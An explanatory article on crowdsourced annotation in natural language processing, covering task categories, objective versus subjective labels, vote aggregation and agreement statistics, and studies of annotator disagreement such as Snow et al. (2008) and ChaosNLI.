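# Crowdsourced labelling, evaluation and text production in natural language processing, and the difference between objective and subjective labels

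## Three kinds of crowdsourced task, and two kinds of label

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with programs for reading, translating and writing human language. Most of these programs learn from examples, many of which people have to supply, such as sentences with the nouns marked, translations with a score attached, and captions for photographs. Researchers used to hire linguists or linguistics students to do this. From the mid-2000s, many researchers turned to crowdsourcing platforms, websites where they can pay hundreds of strangers to do small tasks from their own computers. These workers are called crowdworkers. An annotator is anyone, crowdworker or expert, who gives an item a label or a score.

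Some of these tasks have an answer that stays the same whoever does them. Any competent reader of English will mark "lobster" as a noun. Other tasks, such as judging whether a joke is offensive, draw different answers from different people. If two crowdworkers disagree about the noun, one of them has made a mistake and the researcher can throw that answer away, but if they disagree about the joke, throwing one answer away may remove a sound judgment. How many people to ask, how to check their work and how to combine their answers depend on the kind of task, and it is not always easy to tell which kind a task is.

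### How a platform runs a task

Amazon Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, became the platform academic researchers used most, and closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Its way of dividing up work is still standard. Amazon called a person who posted tasks a requester and a person who did them a worker. Each task was a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, a self-contained job such as naming the colour of a car in a photograph. A requester with 10,000 images to sort would post 10,000 separate tasks, and hundreds of workers could work on them at the same time.

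Workers browsed a list that gave each task's title, description, reward and time limit, and Amazon warned requesters that people would skip tasks that paid too little for the effort. Gadiraju, Demartini and colleagues (2015), in *Human Beyond the Machine*, reported that five cents was the most common reward in 2014, based on about 130 million tasks posted over the preceding five years. Once a worker submitted an answer, the requester could approve it, which released the payment, or reject it. If the requester did neither, the platform approved the answer automatically after a set time.

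Requesters never meet the workers, so they need other ways to tell careful answers from careless ones. They can restrict who may take the task, by location or past performance, or plant questions whose answers they already know. Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, studied records of 27 million tasks done by more than 70,000 workers between 2012 and 2016 on a large commercial marketplace, which they had agreed not to name. Workers there first took test tasks, and the marketplace used the results to calculate a trust score. Requesters could set a minimum accuracy and a minimum time per task, and could exclude workers who chose one option too often.

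Test questions wrongly flag some reliable workers. Gadiraju and colleagues sorted 1,000 survey-takers by whether they passed such questions. They found that some of those who failed had followed the instructions and given valid answers everywhere else, but had got a test question wrong through inattention, tiredness or boredom.

The third common check is to give the same item to several workers. Amazon recommended this both to check quality, where the extra answers expose mistakes, and to collect several data points on subjective questions, where every answer is a result in its own right. The platform handled both cases identically, so they differed only in how the requester used the answers. Test questions are less flexible because they need a right answer from the start. A test question about whether a joke is funny would select workers who share the requester's sense of humour.

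### Labelling, evaluation and production

The most useful classification of what crowdworkers do for NLP comes from *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), a survey about research ethics. It covers the 6,776 papers that three leading conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) accepted from 2015 to 2020. In 703 of them, about one in ten, the researchers had employed crowdworkers directly. The yearly count rose from 59 in 2015 to 180 in 2020, partly because the conferences grew, but the share of all papers also rose, from 7% to 12%. Researchers used Mechanical Turk for 80% of the tasks.

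Shmueli and colleagues sorted the tasks into three categories. In labelling (34%), workers process existing data and choose or compose a label for it. Researchers describe this work with verbs such as "annotate", "identify" and "check", and often use the labels to train a model. In evaluation (43%), workers score data by criteria that the researcher has fixed beforehand, such as fluency, coherence or originality. Researchers describe this work with the verbs "rate", "judge", "rank" and "choose", and the data is usually machine-generated text. In production (23%), workers write something new, such as a caption for a video clip, a story to go with a series of pictures, or a set of questions and answers. Shmueli and colleagues also count translation as production.

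In 10% of the crowdsourcing papers, the researchers used more than one category of task. A common pairing was production followed by evaluation, in which workers write examples, the researchers train a model on them, and workers then judge the model's output.

Only labelling divides further, into objective and subjective labelling. In objective labelling, the label the researcher wants is factual and does not depend on the worker. The standard examples are part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on), marking the names of people and places, and transcribing speech. In subjective labelling, the label may depend on the worker's personality, cultural background, opinions or mood. Examples include naming the emotion in a text, spotting sarcasm in a tweet and deciding whether a post is hate speech.

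These definitions concern the label the researcher wants, not how much the workers agree. An objective task can produce plenty of disagreement, because tired workers mislabel nouns, and a subjective task can produce almost none, as when everyone calls a furious review negative. Measuring disagreement is therefore not enough to sort tasks into the two kinds. Researchers have also found lasting disagreement on questions about sentence meaning that they had set up as factual.

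### What an answer gives away about the worker

Shmueli and colleagues drew this division to determine when crowdworkers need protection. Under the United States rule on research ethics, a person counts as a human subject if a researcher obtains and uses information about them. Most NLP researchers assumed that this did not apply to people tagging text, and only 14 of the 703 papers mentioned an ethics board. But a worker's judgment about hate speech can suggest their politics, and the questions they invent can reveal their interests and culture. Shmueli and colleagues therefore ranked the categories by the risk of exposing sensitive information: low for objective labelling, medium for subjective labelling and for evaluation, and high for production.

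Ranking tasks by how much they expose about the worker also roughly ranks them by how much the output depends on the worker, although the ranking was not designed for that purpose. An answer can reveal something about a person only to the extent that a different person might have answered differently. If every competent worker would give a word the same tag, a researcher who sees the tag learns nothing about who gave it.

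The match is imperfect. Mechanical Turk told requesters how long each worker had taken, which revealed something about the worker even in noun tagging. Random carelessness, by contrast, makes the output vary without revealing anyone's opinions. The ranking is also a judgment about typical cases, and Shmueli and colleagues did not set out to measure it. Tight instructions can move a production task far down the scale, as the following example shows.

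### One restaurant review in every category

"Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" is a toy example from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a dataset for testing methods that try to explain why a language model gave the output it did. To build the dataset, crowdworkers rewrote and labelled 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Some of the instructions in the table come from *CEBaB*, and the others are ordinary NLP tasks applied to the same sentence.

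| Category | Instruction | A possible answer | Exposure of the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective labelling | Mark the nouns. | lobster, decor, waiter | Low |
| Subjective labelling | Give the review an overall rating from 1 to 5 stars. | 4 | Medium |
| Evaluation | A program wrote this sentence. Score its fluency from 1 to 5. | 3 | Medium |
| Production | Rewrite the review so that the food is bad and all else stays the same. | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | High |

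Identifying the nouns is not a matter of opinion, but choosing the number of stars is. A reader who cares mostly about food might give four, and one who has just been insulted by a waiter might give two. Fluency is less straightforward than it sounds because the sentence has no verb. Some people will mark it down for that, while others will accept it as normal in a short review.

Abraham and colleagues also asked workers whether each review was positive or negative about food, service, ambiance and noise, or whether it was impossible to tell. This question doesn't fit neatly into either the objective or the subjective kind, because it concerns sentiment but asks the worker to report what the reviewer felt. For service, the words "rude waiter" are enough to answer it. Five workers labelled each text, and a label counted as the majority if at least three chose it. For 99% of the rewrites, the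 majority label for the edited aspect was the one the rewriter intended. On the five-star rating, 88% of texts reached a majority.

Some of the gap between 99% and 88% may reflect the difference between a nearly factual question and a matter of taste. But the two figures also measure slightly different things, and five options give people more ways to disagree than three. If five workers picked at random, with every option equally likely, three or more would agree 63% of the time with three options and 29% of the time with five. Compared with that baseline, the star ratings look remarkably consistent.

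The rewriting task belongs to the category that should reveal the most about the worker. An open request to describe a bad meal probably would reveal a lot, but here the instruction fixed the topic, the aspect to change and the direction of the change. Two people who follow such an instruction will choose different words, but the property the researcher needs will be the same. Abraham and colleagues found that a worker's identity had negligible predictive power in their data.

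### Where the categories blur

Suppose two crowdworkers have each rewritten the lobster review and a third chooses the better version. The task is an evaluation in form, and "choose" is one of the verbs Shmueli and colleagues list for that category. It is also an evaluation in purpose if the researcher counts the choices to find out which of two systems writes better. But the researcher may instead collect thousands of these choices, called preference comparisons, and use them to train a reward model, a program that scores new texts and that developers use to train chat systems. Each choice then becomes a subjective training label, even though the crowdworker sees the same task.

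The three categories conflate what the worker does with what the researcher wants it for. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, record the two separately. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Each task has a type, which may be choosing from fixed categories, rating on a scale, marking spans or structure in a text, comparing items, or writing. Its intended use is building a resource, judging a model's output, or measuring how well humans do. Under this scheme, a preference comparison is always recorded as a comparison, and the intended use shows whether it served to build training data or to judge a system. The scheme has no field for whether the answer depends on the person giving it, but they set apart papers on subjective and social topics, where they expect researchers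 to describe their annotators' backgrounds.

Transcription counts as objective labelling and translation as production, although both turn given material into text. This makes sense if tasks are classified by how much the result depends on the worker, because good transcripts of the same recording will nearly match, unlike good translations of the same letter. Evaluation has no objective category, even though some criteria are close to factual. A worker can check whether a summary gives the right date for a battle, but how elegant the summary is depends on the reader.

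### Other ways to sort crowd work

Researchers outside NLP have classified the same work for other purposes. Jain and colleagues gave every task in their marketplace a goal, an operation and a type of data. The goals include sentiment analysis, transcription and language understanding (about 17% of the tasks they labelled). The operations are the basic steps that a requester combines, such as filtering items into classes (33% of tasks), rating them (13%), and extracting or generating information. The star rating of the lobster review has sentiment analysis as its goal, rating as its operation and text as its data. This scheme is useful to people who run a marketplace or design its software, because it shows that requesters pursue ambitious goals mostly through filtering and rating, so improving those two steps would help almost everywhere. It is little help in deciding what to do when workers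 disagree, because it classes both "is this word a noun?" and "is this post hateful?" as filtering.

Gadiraju and colleagues asked 567 crowdworkers what tasks they had done and grouped the replies by goal into six classes: finding information, verifying it, interpreting it, creating content, answering surveys, and opening content, such as a video. The last two have no clear place in the scheme of Shmueli and colleagues, which covers only what NLP researchers ask for. The six classes better reflect the range of work crowdworkers do, but classifying tasks by goal raises the same difficulty as classifying preference comparisons, because tasks with identical workflows can fall into different classes when their final goals differ.

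A still broader division is based on why people take part. Ustalov (2014), in *Towards Crowdsourcing and Cooperation in Linguistic Resources*, adopts three genres from an earlier survey: games that produce data as a by-product of play, volunteer projects such as Wikipedia, and "mechanized labor", in which people complete questionnaires on a central platform for tiny payments. Mechanical Turk is the standard example of this last genre, and Ustalov notes that researchers often write "crowdsourcing" when they mean only this genre.

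### From several answers to one label, and how to measure agreement

Suppose five crowdworkers give the lobster review 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 stars. Most datasets need a single value to train or test a model on, called the gold label, which the dataset's makers treat as correct. Combining the five answers into one is called aggregation. A majority vote gives 4 and an average gives 3.4. The dataset's makers could also keep the label distribution (60% for four stars, 20% each for three and two), or publish disaggregated labels, which show each worker's answer.

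Kunilovskaya and colleagues list other ways to settle disagreement: an expert decides, a further annotator breaks the tie, the annotators talk until they agree, or more reliable annotators' votes are given more weight. For their own gold labels, two researchers coded each task independently and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. Gold records for 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time.

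Before trusting a gold label, researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators gave the same label. The raw percentage can mislead, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Kappa statistics correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less. For two annotators, chance agreement is calculated from how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two people mark 100 reviews for whether they mention noise, and agree on 88. If each said "yes" to half of the reviews, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76. If each said "yes" to only ten, and they still agreed on 88, chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.88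 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Cohen's kappa is the version for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles missing answers.

The agreement between Kunilovskaya and colleagues' own coders shows this effect. The coders agreed on a task's intended use 81.7% of the time and on its type 73.2% of the time. Correcting for chance reverses the order, with an alpha of 0.535 for intended use and 0.660 for type. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 61% on use and 21% on type. Chance agreement is higher on use because there are fewer uses than types to choose from, and most tasks have one of two uses. The most extreme case was whether a paper gave its annotators' country of origin. Hardly any did, so the coders agreed 88.7% of the time, but alpha was −0.05. The team attributed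 this to the rarity of positive cases, not to real disagreement.

Neither the raw percentage nor kappa can separate mistakes from differences of opinion. Jain and colleagues had no correct answers for the tasks in their marketplace, so they measured disagreement instead of error. Among all pairs of workers who had answered the same question about the same item, they calculated the share whose answers differed. They took a high score to mean that a task was badly designed or hard. The lobster ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 score 0.7, because seven of the ten possible pairs differ. Five people clicking at random could easily produce that score, and so could five attentive people who disagree about how much a rude waiter matters.

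## Five labelling tasks on Mechanical Turk in 2008

Comparing crowdworkers' answers with experts' labels for the same items can show how many of the answers are mistakes, provided the experts are right. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tried this on Mechanical Turk in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008) to find out whether non-experts could replace trained annotators, whose work was slow and expensive. They took five tasks with existing expert labels and collected ten answers for every item, each from a different account. Workers either picked from a short list of options or entered a number within a fixed range. The instructions were brief, with examples wherever possible. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

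| Task | Items | Labels | Cost | Ten workers combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | 177 | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% match the gold label | Best program in a 2007 contest: 98% |
| Word similarity | 30 | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with published scores | Ten people in a 1999 study: 0.958 |
| Event order | 462 | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% match the gold label | None for this version of the task |
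| Textual entailment | 800 | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% match the gold label | Experts relabelling parts of the data: 91% to 96% |
| Emotion in headlines | 100 | 7,000 | $2.00 | Correlation of 0.669 with the experts' average | A single expert: 0.576 |

In the word sense task, workers read a paragraph containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of an organisation such as a company, the head of a country other than the United States, or the US president. The workers' majority answer matched the gold label on 176 of the 177 paragraphs. The other paragraph began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", but the gold label was the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers disagreed with that label. Snow and colleagues corrected it, which raised the workers' score to 100%.

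For event order, workers saw two verbs from a text and chose which event happened first. In a witness's account of a plane exploding, for instance, "blew" happens before "saw". The experts who labelled the original data had an agreement of only 0.77, but they were choosing among fourteen time relations and marking nouns as well as verbs. Snow and colleagues kept only the verb pairs that the experts had labelled "strictly before" or "strictly after", so the workers scored their 94% on a much easier task.

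In the word similarity task, workers scored 30 pairs of words from 0 to 10 for similarity. The pairs ranged from near-synonyms such as "boy" and "lad" to unrelated words such as "noon" and "string". Ten people finished the whole task in under eleven minutes. The result is a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match and 0 as no relation. People's scores for these pairs have matched closely in every study, even though there is no objectively correct choice between a 9 and a 10 for "boy" and "lad".

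Textual entailment, now more often called natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a report that the government plans to raise oil prices. The workers scored 89.7%, their lowest result on the tasks with fixed answers, and their instructions may partly explain this. As Beigman Klebanov and Beigman point out in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (2010), the experts had worked from a definition that assumed common background knowledge, and had accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. Snow and colleagues told workers to assume they knew nothing beyond the text. For one pair, workers had to decide whether "Sirhan killed Kennedy" follows from a sentence that reports only that Sirhan shot him. The gold label is yes, but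 a worker who followed the instructions strictly would answer no.

### Why a vote removes mistakes

On the three tasks with fixed answers, Snow and colleagues combined the ten answers by majority vote and broke ties at random. A vote can be more accurate than any of the people voting. Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so that one worker's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

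- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

The multipliers 5 and 10 count the different ways of choosing who is wrong. The total is 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for an odd number of workers, 2N + 1, who all have accuracy p:

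q = Σ C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1−p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

Here q is the chance that the majority is right, i is the number of wrong answers, and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose which workers give them. If each worker is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three workers and 90% with nine. If each worker is right 90% of the time, three workers reach 97% and further votes add little. Voting doesn't improve accuracy when workers are right 50% of the time, and it lowers accuracy when they are right less often. For example, five workers with 40% accuracy produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

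These figures depend heavily on workers making errors independently. Suppose workers are right 90% of the time on half the items and can only guess on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is now right only 75% of the time. Hiring a thousand more workers would not raise that figure, because the majority vote on the second half would still be a guess. Workers can also share a mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a project to mark names in text where the annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. Collecting more votes on such items only makes the wrong label look more reliable.

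Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found signs of such a mixture in the entailment data. They paid 441 workers for twenty new labels on each of the same 800 pairs, then looked for the simplest statistical model that fit the answers. A model with two kinds of pair, clear yes and clear no, did not fit, but one with three kinds did. The workers strongly favoured one answer on about 640 pairs, and on the other 159 they answered yes about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Researchers have since asked whether people who disagree about such pairs are making mistakes.

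### Giving better workers more weight

A plain majority vote also treats all workers as equally accurate, as Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013) note in their survey *Crowd Labeling*. On the entailment task, however, some workers were very accurate, some were careless and a few gave nearly random answers. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimated that about a fifth of the workers available for any given pair ignored the text and said yes roughly 74% of the time.

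The usual remedy comes from medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently and often nobody knows the true answer. Dawid and Skene showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model gives each annotator a probability for every possible answer given every possible true label. For a yes-or-no question, it only needs to estimate how often the annotator says yes when the truth is yes, and how often when the truth is no. The model assumes that each item has one true label and that, given that label, the annotators err independently.

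There is an obvious circularity, since measuring errors requires the true labels and working out the true labels requires the error rates. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm gets round it by alternating between the two:

1. Take a provisional label for each item, for example from a majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional labels, and fill in that annotator's table.
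3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Snow and colleagues already had expert labels, so they could skip this loop and fill in each worker's table by counting the worker's right and wrong answers on gold items. They then combined the votes on a new item with Bayes' rule:

odds of yes = prior odds × (chance of worker 1's answer if the truth is yes / chance of it if the truth is no) × (the same ratio for worker 2) × ...

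Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the result is a weighted vote in which each worker's weight is the logarithm of their ratio.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and a worker with 90% accuracy says yes while two workers with 60% accuracy say no. If the truth is yes, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of yes, so the weighted vote gives yes where a majority vote would give no. It would take six 60% workers saying no to change the decision. A majority vote among the original three would be right 79% of the time, less often than the best worker alone. Sheng and colleagues found that this happens with any three workers whose accuracies are far enough apart.

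Recording a full table for each worker, rather than just an overall accuracy, has other advantages. The workers who said yes 74% of the time regardless of the text have a ratio of 0.74 / 0.74 = 1, so their votes don't affect the result. A worker who says yes too easily can still be very informative. If they say yes to 99% of true entailments and 60% of false ones, a yes from them is weak evidence, but a no favours "no" by 0.40 / 0.01, or 40 to 1. Even workers who are usually wrong are useful, because the formula counts their votes in reverse.

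Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in which two annotators choose label A and a third chooses B, and B is the true label for 80% of all items. Multiplying each label's frequency by the relevant entries in the annotators' tables gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for B. B therefore has a probability of 89%, even though two of the three annotators chose A. The error rates alone would favour B by about 2 to 1, and B's greater frequency raises this to about 8 to 1.

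In the 2008 data, weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on entailment and 3.4 on event order, compared with a plain majority vote of the same workers. But the test was generous to weighting, because Snow and colleagues used expert labels for 95% of the data. They split the items into twenty parts and labelled each part with tables based on the other nineteen. A researcher who hires crowdworkers to avoid paying experts will have far fewer expert labels to learn from.

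Despite the number of labels, the tables for many workers rested on little evidence. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues found that at least half of the 164 workers on the entailment task had labelled only 20 pairs. They compared six statistical models on three of the 2008 datasets and one larger dataset from an online game. Models that described annotators individually generally did best, but those that estimated each annotator separately, as Dawid and Skene's does, could overfit when someone had given only a few answers. One solution is to move the estimates for workers with few labels towards the group average.

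### What counts as expert on an emotion

A vote, weighted or not, can correct errors only if each item has one true label. The word "president" in the sentence about Egypt does have one, and anyone who rereads the sentence can see that the gold label was wrong.

Snow and colleagues also chose tasks that suited the assumption. The 800 entailment pairs came from a contest whose organisers had discarded pairs that experts disagreed about or that looked controversial. The senses of "president" are easy to tell apart, unlike those of some other words. In a project described by Passonneau and Carpenter, trained annotators matched 116 words to the senses in WordNet, a large lexical database. They agreed almost perfectly on some words and no more than chance would predict on others.

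The labels for the emotion task came from *SemEval-2007 Task 14* (Strapparava and Mihalcea, 2007), in which six people used sliders to rate news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They used another slider, from −100 to 100, to rate how negative or positive each headline was overall. The instructions were to consider the emotional words and the overall feeling of the headline, and to follow a "first intuition". One set of scores for "Outcry at N Korea 'nuclear test'" was 40 for surprise, 30 each for anger, disgust and fear, 20 for sadness and 0 for joy. Strapparava and Mihalcea called these six people annotators, but Snow and colleagues called them experts.

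Snow and colleagues measured each expert's quality by correlating that person's scores with the average of the other five experts' scores. The mean correlation across the six emotions was 0.576, ranging from 0.459 for anger to 0.711 for fear. A single crowdworker's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.417, while the average of four crowdworkers reached 0.589, slightly above one expert. Matching an expert took two crowdworkers for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten fell just short, at 0.689. A dollar bought 3,500 crowdworker labels, which Snow and colleagues calculated were equivalent to at least 875 expert labels.

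That price depends on what "expert level" means. On the word sense task, an expert is someone who gets the sense right. On the emotion task, reaching expert level means coming as close to the average of five people's reactions as another member of the same small group typically does. An expert who finds headlines about nuclear tests more frightening than the others do will score badly without having misread anything, and will also lower the level crowdworkers have to reach. Ten crowdworkers together scored 0.669, well above the typical expert, but this doesn't make them better judges of fear or joy. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, and an average of several experts would probably have beaten a single expert too.

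Experts agreed better with the pool once it included non-experts, which Snow and colleagues took as another sign of quality. But by their figures, average agreement across the six emotions rose only from 0.576 to 0.580 (the printed average is 0.603, apparently because two numbers in the table were swapped), and agreement fell for three of the six.

They also tried a version of the weighted vote for numerical scores. It models each worker's score as the true score plus a personal shift and random noise, then corrects for the shift. This improved the correlation by only 0.6% on average. A worker's shift can come from a habit worth correcting, such as never moving a slider past halfway, or from being more easily saddened by the news. The method removes both as bias, just as a majority vote discards a minority's opinions along with its mistakes.

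### Training a program on the workers' labels

Snow and colleagues also used the emotion scores to train a simple program. It gave each word the average score of the training headlines that contained it, and it scored a new headline by averaging the scores of those of its words that appeared in the training headlines. They trained it on 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. For each expert, they trained one version on that expert's scores and compared its output with the average of the other five experts' scores. They trained further versions on the crowdworkers' scores and tested them against the same averages.

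Over the six emotions, programs trained on a single expert's labels reached an average correlation of 0.116. Programs trained on one set of crowdworker labels, with one worker's score per headline, reached 0.135, and averaging all ten sets raised this to 0.185. Programs trained on one set beat those trained on a single expert on five of the seven scales, though by only 0.001 on surprise. On the overall positive-or-negative scale, it took two sets to beat a single expert. On joy, the expert-trained programs stayed slightly ahead even of those trained on all ten sets.

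This is odd, because individual crowdworkers had matched the experts less well than the experts matched one another. Snow and colleagues guessed that the crowdworkers' diversity explained the result. Any one person, expert or not, may have a strong bias, and a program trained on that person's scores will reproduce it. A single set of crowdworker labels could contain scores from several people, each covering different headlines, so their biases would partly cancel out.

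They did not test this guess. They could have divided the 100 headlines among the six experts, trained the program on the mixture and checked whether it beat the programs trained on one expert each. All the correlations were also low, as expected from a program trained on only 100 headlines, so differences as small as 0.02 may not mean much. Still, the guess makes sense for emotion, because the program had to predict the average reaction of five people, and scores from several people are likely to be closer to that average than scores from one. Mixing annotators would not help in this way with the senses of "president", because careful people all give the same label.

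## Disagreement about what a sentence implies

Crowdworkers split almost evenly on about a fifth of the 2008 entailment pairs when Beigman Klebanov and Beigman collected new labels for them. A vote cannot show whether half of those workers were wrong or whether the pairs had two reasonable answers. Natural language inference is a good task for studying this difference because researchers set it up to be factual. The annotator takes the first sentence (the premise) as true and labels the second (the hypothesis) as entailment if it is then true, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if it could be either.

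In one pair from MNLI, a widely used inference dataset, someone complains that a place, apparently a baseball stadium, is "not large enough", and recalls a game when "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) explain both answers in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*. The speaker says the place is too small and that people had to squeeze in, which supports entailment, but forty thousand is a lot of people, which supports contradiction. The annotators may simply have had different ideas of what counts as "many", without either group misreading the text.

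### Collecting more answers

Five labels are too few to show whether a split is due to chance. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such splits persist as more people answer. They took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets and asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers to rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and those with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

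If a pair has one true answer and people stray from it at random, the ratings should form a single bell curve, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should have two peaks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture of bell curves, with the number of curves chosen to fit the data. They then checked which model better predicted the ten remaining ratings. Extra peaks fitted to a few stray answers would have made the predictions worse.

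Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted better. Most pairs had a single peak, so one answer described them well. About 20% had a second peak that carried more than a fifth of the weight, and few had a third peak. In one pair with a second peak, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. The 20% may be a little high, since a second curve also helps to fit ratings that cluster at one end of the slider and tail off towards the middle.

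For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) kept the usual three labels and collected 100 answers per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, contains pairs from MNLI and from SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are image captions. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They also relabelled items from αNLI, a related task in which annotators pick the event that better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. They then asked a separate group for another 100 labels for each of 200 items from each dataset.

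| Dataset | Items | Majority label changed | Second group's majority matches the first group's | Second group's majority matches the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 25% | 94% | 77.5% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 32% | 86% | 66% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 11% | 97% | 88.5% |

The changes in the SNLI and MNLI pairs amount to only about 4% and 5% of the full sets these pairs came from. Many of the original gold labels arose by chance because few annotators had labelled each pair. For example, three of five annotators had decided that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. On other pairs, the workers remained split. One caption describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". Half of the new workers chose entailment and half chose neutral.

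The second group reproduced both the majority labels and the way the first group's labels were split. On a scale from 0 (identical label distributions) to 1 (the maximum distance), the two groups were 0.04 to 0.07 apart on average. An equal split across all labels was 0.30 to 0.38 away from the first group's distribution.

Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use agreement to check quality and screened the workers instead. Everyone had to answer five easy items correctly and then do well on a training set. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden test, chosen from items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had agreed. On the inference pairs, about 40% of workers failed the entry test, and later checks blocked 14%. Those who stayed reached about 92% accuracy on the test items. If every pair had one right answer and workers erred independently 8%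 of the time, about 8 of 100 would dissent, give or take 3, and a 50–50 split would practically never happen.

A split that comes back with new workers is therefore not random clicking, but it could still contain mistakes that both groups share.

### Disputed parts of speech

Even part-of-speech tagging, the standard example of a task with objective labels, has disputed cases. Jiang and de Marneffe mention "social" in "social media", which could be an adjective or a noun. Like an adjective, it describes "media", but a noun can fill the same position, as in "news media".

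In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) asked whether annotation projects should try to minimise such disagreement. They analysed tagged datasets and found that annotators disagreed systematically across different kinds of text and, to some extent, across languages. Slips of attention would have left a more random pattern. The researchers concluded that most disagreements concerned debatable cases, not errors.

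This does not make the tag for "lobster" doubtful. Two people who tag "social" differently may still understand "social media" the same way and disagree only about where one grammatical category ends and another begins. A project can settle that with a rule in its guidelines and lose little. A rule about how many people count as "many" would be harder to write, and it would replace the annotators' own understanding of the sentence with the researcher's.

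### Mistakes, ambiguity and values

Annotators can disagree because of mistakes, ambiguity or differences in values. A mistake is a label that the annotator would not defend on a second look, for example one caused by a misreading or a wrong click. Ambiguity means that the text or the question allows more than one answer. Differences in values cause disagreement when people understand the text and the question in the same way but care about different things, as when they disagree about whether a joke is offensive.

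Researchers have drawn up several similar lists of the sources of disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) uses one that traces disagreement to the sentence, the guidelines or the annotator, so it groups careless annotators with those who have different background knowledge. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes another, by Sandri and colleagues, that separates sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement in offensive-language labelling.

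Barbara Plank introduced the term human label variation in 2022. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses it for cases where annotators give different labels for valid reasons, so it covers disagreement that comes from ambiguity or values but not from mistakes.

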